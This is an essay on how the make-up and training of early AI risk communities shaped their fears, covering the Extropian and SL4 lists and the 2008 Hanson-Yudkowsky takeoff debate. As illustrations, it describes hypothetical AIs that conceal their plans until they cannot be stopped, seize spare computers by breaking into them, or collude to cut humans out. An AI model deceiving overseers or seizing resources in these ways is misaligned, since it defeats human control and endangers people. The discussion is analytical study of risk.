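# How the make-up of early AI risk communities shaped which dangers they feared

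## How a community's make-up could shape its fears

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a decline from which humanity never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites versions of this worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and, about a century later, from the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. A community devoted to the problem began to form only in about 2000, around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Most who joined them in the early years were young men in the United States and Britain trained in computing, philosophy or the hard sciences.

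This community became known for fearing a lone superintelligence, a single AI far more capable than all humans that gains control before any rival can check it. That is one threat model, an account of how harm would come about (what fails, who or what causes it, and by which steps). Other threat models put the failure in markets, companies and governments, and for a long time they got much less attention. It is harder than it seems to tell whether the community's narrow make-up had anything to do with this.

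### Two families of threat model

Bostrom's best-known illustration of the lone superintelligence is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose a manufacturer builds one and it learns to improve its own software. Within a few weeks it plans, invents and persuades better than any human. It realizes that people might switch it off, and that their factories and even their bodies contain useful material, so it conceals its plans until nobody can stop it. This is a misaligned takeover, in which an AI seizes control in pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. It also involves a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days to months. A slow takeoff would take years or more. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

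The second family has no such moment, or at least not one that matters much. Suppose that over fifteen years banks, newspapers and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI systems from a dozen competing firms. Each system does its job reasonably well. But the trading programs react to one another in ways no firm intended, readers can no longer tell real news from invented, and the officials who understood the payments system have retired. An understaffed regulator approves each new product with little scrutiny. Then a mid-sized bank fails, and none of the remaining officials know how to contain the damage. Most of this is systemic failure, meaning harm that arises from many AI systems, firms and states interacting, with no single one at fault. The regulator's part is institutional failure, in which organisations or governments handle AI badly. Kasirzadeh defends a threat model of this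 kind as the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse.

The families can overlap. A careless regulator might be the reason a lone superintelligence gets built, and one person can fear both. The founders had also thought of the slow version. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes, included one in which humanity's core values "are eroded by evolutionary development", and in 2014 he described a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared from it. Yet in 2024 Kasirzadeh still treated the sudden version as the conventional view. This leaves a difference of emphasis to explain. One explanation is that the founders compared the arguments and found those for a fast takeoff stronger, while the others concern who the founders were.

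### From people to ideas

People may join a group because they already hold its beliefs or are inclined to (self-selection), or they may come to share its beliefs by reading, talking and working within it (socialisation). A poll at a public lecture at Harvard illustrates both on a small scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 attendees' average estimate of the existential risk from AI was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. So the audience had largely arrived convinced, and the event added a few points. The 25 people from universities did not differ significantly from the 64 others, which suggests that people's beliefs were more closely related to their decision to attend than to their occupation. However, there was no comparison group, and opinions given straight after a lecture may not last.

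Training, by contrast, shapes the views of people who had none beforehand. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, essentially on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although everyone knew the same arguments. Vavova (2016) uses this as her central case in *Irrelevant Influences*. If the choice of graduate school can affect people's views this much within a single discipline, training in different disciplines, such as computer science and sociology, presumably affects them more.

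A discipline also gives its members research tools. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025, 72% of them in three subfields: interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training (training models to behave as their makers intend). About 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people. Researchers with these tools will find faults in models but are much less likely to find one in the relationship between a regulator and the firms it oversees. The causation could run the other way, though, since someone who already believes the danger lies in models has good reason to study them, and the founders themselves wrote essays more than they ran experiments.

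A community's make-up could also shape its fears through its members' exposure to particular harms. *Intersectional inequalities in science* (Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) examined 5.4 million articles and 1.6 million first authors in the United States, inferring race and gender from names. In the social sciences, Black authors were strongly represented in work on racial discrimination, Latino authors in work on immigrants, and women in work on gender-based violence. This is only a correlation, but a broad one. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research, and some researchers conclude that the field is likely to neglect problems in India and other non-Western countries. Exposure can hardly explain why young men feared a lone superintelligence, since nobody has ever encountered one. At most, it explains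 why they didn't focus on more immediate harms instead.

A community's fears could also reflect a founder effect, in which the first few members have a lasting influence on what later members read, study and fund. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a path in which a student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the web forums, takes career advice and ends up at a technology company. Forecasting and prize competitions spread the same ideas. An ethnography can trace these channels without measuring how many people they changed. If the founder effect is strong, the make-up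 of the present community may not matter much, because newcomers of every background start from the same essays.

Founders and their successors can also control jobs, money and publication. Coefficient Giving is a foundation close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where to do the most good. Transformer, an outlet whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the foundation has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. One researcher who was hiring told the outlet that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows. Joining the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes, requires the trust of existing members, and a professional job in the field is not enough. The cost of research matters too. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) estimates that a computational paper can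 cost under a thousand dollars, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands.

Ordinary academic science, with its journals and referees, would not necessarily have produced a wider range of fears. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015) argues that professional careers, peer review and large-scale funding have made scientists more conservative about theory over time. An amateur mailing list has faults, but its members can pursue an idea that no referee would approve.

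### How much a change of members can do

Part of the question is plain arithmetic. Take a hypothetical community in which 20% of the men and 10% of the women name AI as the top danger. If the group is 90% male, the average is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19%.

With equal numbers of men and women it is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

This is a composition effect, a difference in a group's average belief that comes only from its mix of members. Its size is the change in the mix multiplied by the gap between the subgroups, here 0.4 × 10 points, or 4 points, which is very little for such a drastic change in membership. If the figures had been 60% of men and 10% of women, the same change would have lowered the average from 55% to 35%. A change in the mix alone therefore moves the average a lot only when the subgroups differ greatly.

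Patent data from medicine follow a similar pattern. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. In *Too few women get to invent*, an article for The Conversation, Koning estimated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12%. Assuming women were a tenth of the inventors, the multiplication above gives a little over 13%. This increase is much smaller than the 35% gap between teams, though the missing inventions were still a real loss to the women who went without them.

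The arithmetic assumes that people don't change their minds because of those around them, which can be badly wrong. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, studied 76 all-male American universities that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. The universities switched at different dates and mostly for financial reasons, not because of what their professors wanted to study, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Three to six years later, their researchers were publishing 44% more papers on gender-related topics. The change in the gender of the faculty explained only 6% of that increase. The rest came from changes within each gender, and researchers who had been there all along, most of them men, increased their gender-related output by 57% a year. New courses, psychology experiments on the new students and co-authorship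 with women all seem to have contributed.

The 6% figure should be treated with caution because faculties turn over slowly, and six years may be too short for new appointments to show. Even so, the newcomers mattered mainly through their effect on the people already there, which a calculation of averages would have missed. Both studies also concern subjects with an obvious tie to the researcher, since a woman has reasons to care about women's health that most men lack. No comparable tie links being a man to fearing a paperclip machine, so gender probably has a weaker effect on threat models.

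### Three tests

Three questions help to separate these explanations in any particular community.

1. *Do beliefs differ by demographic within the group?* Surveys of the public often find gaps in risk perception by gender and race. If men and women in the same AI community give the same answers, however, a different mix of those same people would leave the average where it was. The weakness of this test is self-selection: the women who joined may have been unusually receptive to the group's ideas, and women in general might have brought others.

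2. *Do groups of different make-up fear different things?* A difference fits the idea that make-up matters without proving it, because the groups will also differ in their founders, their funders and the decade in which they formed. It is more telling when two groups of much the same people fear different things, since make-up cannot then be the explanation.

3. *Do beliefs move when make-up does, or without it?* If the same sort of people change their minds within a few years, then new evidence, new arguments or new money probably did the work. Truffa and Wong could go further because the universities chose their dates for unrelated reasons. AI communities offer nothing so clean, since the people who join them choose to.

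### Origin and truth

Even if a community passes all three tests and its make-up plainly did shape its fears, this doesn't show that the fears are unfounded. Logicians call that inference the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. If nurses had first proposed the idea of a lone superintelligence, the arguments for and against it would be the same.

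The origins of a belief can matter, though. Vavova imagines someone who watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy and concludes that it works. An email then tells her that half the viewers received hidden cues pushing them towards a particular reading of the data. She cannot argue that she must have been in the other half because pet therapy does work. Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She rejects the stricter demand that people first prove their own reliability, because hardly any belief would survive it. Under her rule, Cohen should revise his belief, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy and so was as likely to be mistaken as anyone else.

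An AI researcher is in Cohen's position if she thinks that equally able people with different training, who saw the same arguments, would have ended up worrying about markets and government agencies. She is not in that position if she has independent grounds for thinking that her training helps, for instance because it taught her how software fails. The same applies to a sociologist who fears institutions, since she also learned that fear somewhere. In many cases between these two, the origin of a belief is troubling but does not justify giving it up. Yarandi argues in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors* that the belief's origin is then a reason to investigate further.

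Origins are more informative about where to look for overlooked theories. *Gender and the Biological Sciences* (Okruhlik, 1994) starts from the premise that scientists compare a theory only with rivals that someone has developed enough to test. If all of these theories come from people with the same blind spot, even a fair comparison will pick the best of a limited set, and that theory will look better confirmed after each test. Okruhlik's example is fertilisation. Photographs of sea urchins from 1895 showed small projections extending from the egg to the sperm, but biologists largely ignored them for most of a century, while the standard account described the sperm as active and the egg as passive. The observation became important once a rival account gave the egg a role. Okruhlik claims that a community with more starting points will produce more rival theories, which doesn't require women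 to reason differently from men.

By that standard, including slow erosion on a list, as Bostrom did in 2002, was not enough. Someone also had to work out its steps, its early signs and the conditions under which it would not happen. Until then, it could not easily compete with a scenario that had years of detailed argument behind it.

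## The Extropian and SL4 mailing lists, 1990s to 2006

People on email lists worked out most of the early detail of the lone superintelligence scenario. The Extropians list began in 1991 as an offshoot of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and T. O. Morrow, two graduate students in California, had launched in 1988. Its readers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and most of them also distrusted government. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002), the list and its offshoots attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another extropian. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) remembers some regulars as more thoughtful than most, including the programmer Hal Finney, Robin Hanson, who became an economist, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student.

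Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998. They wanted to bring in transhumanists of every political view and to make the subject academically respectable. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

Yudkowsky, who also wrote for the Extropians list, started a smaller one called SL4 in 2000. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale he had devised for how strange a future people could contemplate calmly, so it discouraged people who found such talk absurd from joining. He was 20 and had left school after the eighth grade when he founded the Singularity Institute that same year, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

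The institute was founded to build a superintelligence sooner. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. By 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he had concluded that the makers of such a mind would have to design its goodwill deliberately. His age group, gender and education had not changed, so they cannot explain why he changed his mind.

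### Who the members were

In a poll of extropians in February and March 2002, more than 80% of respondents were men and 8% chose "other", so at most 12% were women. About 58% were between 16 and 30, and most had done some postgraduate study. Hughes, a sociologist active in the movement, traces it to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture". But 60% of respondents earned less than $50,000 a year and 24% earned $100,000 or more, though many of the poorest were presumably students. The artist Natasha Vita-More, a leading extropian, rejected Hughes's description in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002), pointing to forerunners such as FM-2030, a futurist of Iranian background who was born in Belgium. Hughes gives no figures for race or occupation and does not say how many people replied.

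The WTA was less American but no less male. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the WTA's surveys of 2004 and 2005, and that 45% of the membership lived in the United States. In the survey that the WTA released in January 2008, 90% of respondents were men, and almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040".

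Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean that a large minority foresaw disaster. That may overstate it, since some respondents could have understood "cataclysmic" as enormous rather than terrible. The question also covered every emerging technology at once. Only 46% thought that humans and posthumans could live in one society, which suggests that some members feared conflict between enhanced and ordinary people more than they feared machines.

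Figures for occupation come from a slightly later online poll of 818 people, described in Pellissier's *Transhumanists* (2012). Of the respondents, 90% were male, 55% were under 30 and 85% were white. Computing and mathematics was the largest occupational group, at 28%, followed by arts, design, entertainment and sports at 13%. Asked to choose a prediction for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% picked accelerating progress followed by a singularity, and 3.7% picked human extinction. The organisers found many respondents through their own social media contacts, so the sample may not represent transhumanists in general. Still, the respondents were much like the early AI risk community in age, gender and occupation, yet few expected the catastrophe for which that community became known.

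We do not know whether beliefs about AI differed by demographic group within these communities. Nobody appears to have surveyed SL4, where worry about AI was most concentrated, and the published results for the larger groups do not compare the fears of men and women, or of programmers and everyone else.

### From the intelligence explosion to seed AI

The central idea was much older than the lists. Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with first stating it clearly, in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough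 to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was 48 and had worked with Turing on German codes during the war. His argument draws little on statistics. It also gives no timetable, so each round of redesign could take a day or a decade. He was hopeful, and opened the article by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, at 81, he wrote in notes later published in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) that "survival" should probably read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines from taking over, which gives a misaligned takeover a systemic cause.

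Vernor Vinge, who gave the singularity its modern meaning, was also 48 when he presented his paper on it in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence could come from computer networks or enhanced humans as well as from a single machine. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science, but he also wrote science fiction, and he described how novelists trying to imagine the future had run into a wall they could not see past. That part of the idea plainly owes something to his work as a novelist. Good and Vinge were both men with mathematical training, but neither was young, so youth might help explain why the idea appealed to people on the lists, but not how it arose.

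Another source was nanotechnology, in the ambitious sense of building things atom by atom. Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, when he was 31. In it he imagined a microscopic machine that copies itself every thousand seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, which turn one machine into

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

If materials and energy lasted, copies of a self-replicating nanomachine would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Members of the Extropians list debated how to guard against this "grey goo". Yudkowsky (2002) claimed in an email that he had been the most worried participant.

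Grey goo has much the same structure as the later AI scenario. A single release is enough, growth is exponential, and any defence must already exist because there is no time to build one afterwards. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, extended the argument to genetic engineering and robots, because these too might copy themselves. Good had described the intelligence explosion two decades before Drexler's book, so that idea cannot have come from Drexler. But the book described how one mistake could be final, and it offered a physical means by which a disembodied AI might act. Yudkowsky used that means in an essay he circulated in 2006, in which an AI designs molecules, orders them from laboratories by email and uses them to build nanotechnology.

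His main addition was "seed AI", a program that starts well below human ability but understands its source code well enough to improve it, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. In Good's version, a new generation of machines might have to wait for new factories and parts. A seed AI only has to rewrite itself and run the result, so the wait could be very short. Of all the steps from Good to the lone superintelligence, this one most clearly reflects its author's training. A self-taught programmer routinely sees code changes take effect within seconds, while someone who had spent years running a factory might have thought first of the delays. In 2008 he argued at length with Hanson about whether a program really could improve itself this way.

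### Other fears from the same training

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who wrote about computing decades earlier, only partly shared the fear of a lone superintelligence, which suggests that being male and technical was not enough to produce it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted that automatic factories would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. He considered machines helpless by themselves and was more afraid that a small group of people would use them to control everybody else. The year before, he had written to the head of the American car workers' union to warn him about automation. In 1960, Wiener also warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it too quickly for them to intervene, so they needed to be sure it was the purpose they really wanted. Today's alignment researchers often quote that passage, but Wiener gave institutions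 far more attention than Yudkowsky later did.

Joseph Weizenbaum is a clearer case of a programmer who came to fear something close to systemic and institutional failure. In 1966, as a computer scientist at MIT, he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists proposed to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should never hand certain decisions to a computer, however well it performs. He also described large programs that many people had written over many years and that no one understood any longer, although organisations still relied on them. Officials could then blame the computer for decisions that nobody had really made.

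Others shared his concern. In the early 1980s computer scientists in Palo Alto formed Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility because they feared that the armed forces would entrust nuclear weapons to unreliable software. They named their annual award after Wiener and gave it to Weizenbaum in 1988. So California had a technical community concerned with the dangers of delegating decisions to computers a few years before *Extropy* appeared there.

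Wiener and Weizenbaum were older than the young men on SL4 and had different experiences. Both were in their fifties when they wrote these books. Weizenbaum's family had fled Nazi Germany when he was 13, and Wiener had worked on anti-aircraft guns before refusing to do any more military research. Perhaps such experiences make people more alert to what institutions do with machines. However, Good spent the war in a government codebreaking office and later wrote about an intelligence explosion. Three biographies are far too few to establish an effect of age, but they do show that men with technical training did not all fear the same thing.

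Most Extropians had no such fear. Hughes writes that when someone on the list raised the possibility of catastrophe, others usually replied that it would be easy to fix or that the rewards justified the risk. Max More told The Observer (1995) that environmental activists often deliberately exaggerated visions of doom. Yudkowsky fairly objected that his own record on grey goo contradicted the charge of complacency, but his was a minority position. His alarm and the optimism around him came from much the same young, male membership.

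### Libertarians and social democrats

The communities differed more in politics than in gender. In the 2002 poll, 56% of extropians called themselves libertarians or anarchists, while 18% were liberal or further left. The WTA's 2005 figures, which Hughes (2006) posted in *Politics of the WTA*, were 22% libertarian and 38% on the left, from American liberals to communists. Hughes, the association's executive director and a democratic socialist, published the table to rebut the charge that he had turned the WTA into a socialist organisation.

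Politics affected how people talked about catastrophe in general. Bostrom and his collaborators wrote in the WTA's founding declaration that intelligent life might go extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies", and in an accompanying document they discussed public policies that might prevent this. According to Hughes, the Extropians generally dismissed such talk and trusted markets to deal with any real threat. The two groups were similar in age and gender but responded differently to the same technologies, and their views of the state seem to be part of the reason.

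It is less clear that politics shaped what they thought AI would do. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, argues that the singularity appealed to libertarians because it seemed inevitable and required no collective action. In this view, only the few programmers writing the first superintelligence could affect the outcome. Yudkowsky had already answered an earlier version of this claim: "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He named progressives who shared his interest, including the novelist Damien Broderick, who expected automation to cause mass unemployment and require a guaranteed income. Broderick evidently saw no conflict between a singularity and a slower economic upheaval.

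Hughes's own later data also count against a simple link between libertarianism and singularitarianism. In a reader survey described in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013), 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. Supporting singularitarianism doesn't necessarily mean fearing AI, and barely half of the supporters expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050. But if the idea had appealed mainly to libertarians, support should have been lower among radical leftists.

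Hughes thinks that people overestimate the chance of a fast takeoff and that "an accumulation of social impacts is far more likely". This is the view one would expect from a sociologist and social democrat. Yudkowsky objected that critics had to answer the technical arguments for a singularity before attributing the belief to a religious impulse. His objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why people on the lists put so much more work into those arguments than into the failures of governments and markets.

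One likely reason is that some regulars considered politics a distraction. Finney (2004), in *POLL: Principles of Extropy*, complained that the list's many political posts were "useless and off topic" and asked members to tie them to something specific to the list. He was objecting, understandably, to familiar disputes between liberals and conservatives. But anyone trying to work out how a regulator might fail to control AI would have had to start with politics.

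## The 2008 takeoff debate between an economist and a self-taught AI theorist

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two regulars from the Extropians list, spent about a month arguing over how AI might come to surpass humanity. They set out their cases in alternating posts on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts along with later ones. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses everything else.

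Hanson and Yudkowsky were both American men and transhumanists who wrote for the same readers and recommended having one's body frozen after death, so gender, nationality and community cannot explain why they disagreed. But Hanson was 49 and an associate professor of economics, with earlier training in physics and philosophy and nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was 29, had no degree and worked at the institute he had founded. Discipline, age and career could all explain the disagreement, and there is no way to separate them with only two people. Hanson may also have chosen economics because he already thought like an economist. Around 1990, while still working in computing, he was proposing betting markets on scientific questions.

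Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that someone should work on making it friendly. Hanson thought they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

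### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky based his argument on the history of design. Natural selection produced brains, and brains produced science and technology. Both improved enormously, but the brains behind them hardly changed between the first farmers and the engineers who built computers. The seed AI he had imagined would break this pattern, because every improvement would also improve the designer. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. He expected such a loop either to peter out quickly or to accelerate rapidly. He thought a smooth rise at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

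Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to answer the objection that returns might diminish well before an AI reaches human ability. Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and he put the shared DNA at 95%, yet only humans have a technological civilisation. Evolution produced this difference in about five million years under roughly constant selection, without needing far longer for each further step. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he guessed that one change had led to another, so that getting better at modelling other apes' minds also helped our ancestors to model their own. The gap might also point to a threshold at which a few final changes bring a huge gain, but he called the evidence for this weak, since five million years allows many separate adaptations.

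Yudkowsky's next point concerned insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution can only try small variations on what already exists, whereas a designer with insight can skip most of the search. He expected a jump once an AI understood the field of AI well enough to rewrite its standard textbook.

Hardware could bring another jump. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Hominid brains grew fivefold in five million years, but an AI that broke into poorly defended computers might gain five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky thought any one of these factors might be enough for a fast takeoff. He spoke of weeks or hours, but later added that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument.

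A reader named Phil asked how someone who declined to make numerical predictions could rule out six months. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people find natural are a tiny part of the possible range, so an AI would probably be either faster or slower. Phil replied that people would do all the early work on any AI, perhaps for many years, and would go on making its parts after that. This seems a strong objection, at least for the early stages, because the speed of an AI that starts out dependent on human programmers and factories is not a random draw from every speed physics allows.

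### Hanson's case

Hanson started from the history of growth. He counted four times when a new and much faster mode of growth had begun: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another was likely within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double somewhere between every week and every month, instead of about every fifteen years. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

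Calling Hanson's side the slow one is therefore a little misleading. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, written by someone who followed the debate as a new reader, describes Hanson as expecting "a gradual affair, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions". This fits Hanson's examples well but not the pace he predicted, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year.

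Hanson mainly disputed the idea that one project would collect the gains. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not, and he thought the main reason was that information had come to leak much more easily. Competitors copy one another, hire from one another and buy from the same suppliers, so an advantage spreads.

Hanson's best historical case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who in 1962 proposed that his team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. It had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before almost anyone else, and it was deliberately trying to improve its own ability to improve. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke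 up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop of self-improvement was too weak because better tools left the engineers' brains unchanged. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many past innovations had also widened the range of things people could change.

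Hanson thought that minds depend mostly on content, meaning a great mass of particular knowledge, and much less on architecture, their basic design. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He later compared minds to cities. New York works because millions of details fit together, and nobody expects a planner with a brilliant theory to design a city that suddenly outcompetes all the others. If a project found twenty deep insights that each doubled its effectiveness, its abilities would multiply by 2²⁰, or about a million, but Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

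### How strong the feedback must be

A simple model helps to show what was at stake in the argument about growth. Let *I* be an AI's ability and *t* the time, and suppose that

dI/dt = k·I^p.

Here *k* sets the overall speed, and *p* sets how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. If *I* starts at 1 and *k* = 0.1, the solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for *p* = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for *p* = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for *p* = 1.5.

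| Feedback | Ability at t = 10 | Ability at t = 20 | Time taken by first and second doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 8.3, then 11.7 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 6.9, then 6.9 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | infinite | 5.9, then 4.1 |

No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so in the last case the model breaks down as the AI approaches some physical limit. Yudkowsky thought that *p* would rise above 1 once an AI was doing its own research. Hanson replied that dozens of factors usually speed one another up and the result is still ordinary exponential growth, with *p* at about 1. Anyone can build a model that predicts an explosion by picking two of those factors and leaving out diminishing returns.

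The units of time also matter. The exponential case takes two decades to reach 7.4 if time is in years, but less than three weeks if it is in days. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made much the same point, noting that the growth rate in Yudkowsky's own exponential equation could take any value, so there was no natural line between fast and slow. The table also shows that people could learn little from the early part of the curve. Halfway to the point where one of the three AIs becomes infinitely able, that AI is less than twice as able as the slowest.

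### One project or many

The equation is the same whether *I* stands for a single project or for the whole AI industry. Even a fast takeoff would not produce a lone superintelligence if thousands of firms shared in it, while a slow one might if a single firm kept every advance to itself. The habits of the two disciplines differed most on whether advances would be shared or kept within one project.

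Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay inside the AI that made them and build on one another, because AIs with different designs could not share concepts. Two such AIs might both see an apple and form a concept of it, but each would store it in its own way, so neither could use the other's. No programmer in 2008 bought ready-made thoughts to add to a new system. Hanson argued that research prototypes were incompatible because researchers earned their reputations by being original, but that commercial products usually begin in great variety and then converge on shared standards. Firms that share standards can also share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them.

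Both men noticed that they were reasoning like members of their professions. When Hanson asked whether the theory fitted past growth rates, Yudkowsky was surprised, because checking "seemed like something only an economist would try to do". He complained that economists ignore how minds work inside, assume they are all roughly human, and vary only their number and price. Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky had invented his own and first applied them to the case people knew least about. Yudkowsky pointed out that all those tests had involved humans. These exchanges are some of the best evidence that training can shape a threat model, although people aren't always right about why they hold their views.

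But Hanson's economics did not lead him to fear systemic failure. He expected AIs to need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they would avoid undermining the institutions that also protected people. He thought humans would own a tiny share of an immense economy, which would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky, not Hanson, described a catastrophe involving many AIs. He argued that even if the AIs shared every improvement, they could easily agree to cut slow and unproductive humans out of the system. So in this case, bringing in an economist made catastrophe seem less likely and did not shift the fear to failures of markets or governments.

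Hanson came closest to a systemic worry when he discussed the debate itself. He feared that if enough powerful groups believed the first to build advanced AI would win everything, each would have reason to race and refuse cooperation, which would make the belief true. Yudkowsky rejected Hanson's term for this, "total tech war", as inflammatory, and said that AI was probably winner-take-all whatever people believed.

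### The readers' verdict

Yudkowsky started the site Less Wrong in early 2009, and 166 of its readers, mostly young men, answered a survey that year. Of the 114 who had a view on the Singularity, 85 (75%) preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's.

This is weak evidence about the arguments. The site was Yudkowsky's, and many of its readers had come because they liked his writing. On average, they had followed the two blogs for about 14 months, so many had probably seen the debate as it happened. They had also read slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's, on average. Readers who had read more were also more likely to accept two other unusual ideas argued on Overcoming Bias, cryonics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. This could be socialisation, but people who agree with a blog also tend to keep reading it.

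The vote is even weaker evidence about the effect of discipline, because the published results do not compare programmers with economists, and the question combined speed, concentration and whether AI or emulated human brains would come first. Still, a quarter of those with an opinion chose the economist's version, so being young, male and technically minded did not determine which side they took. Hanson was not persuaded either. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a short chronology by Dai and Crowley, lists a live rematch in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and a further post by Hanson in 2014.

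### AI as many services

In 2019 Eric Drexler, whose idea of self-copying nanomachines had once alarmed the Extropians, proposed a view closer to Hanson's. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text, designing a circuit or testing software. Some services would carry out AI research, so progress could still accelerate itself and become very fast. But that research would be spread across an industry of tools and people, and no single program would have to rewrite itself or pursue long-term aims. Drexler still saw a danger, since people could use the services to build a powerful agent.

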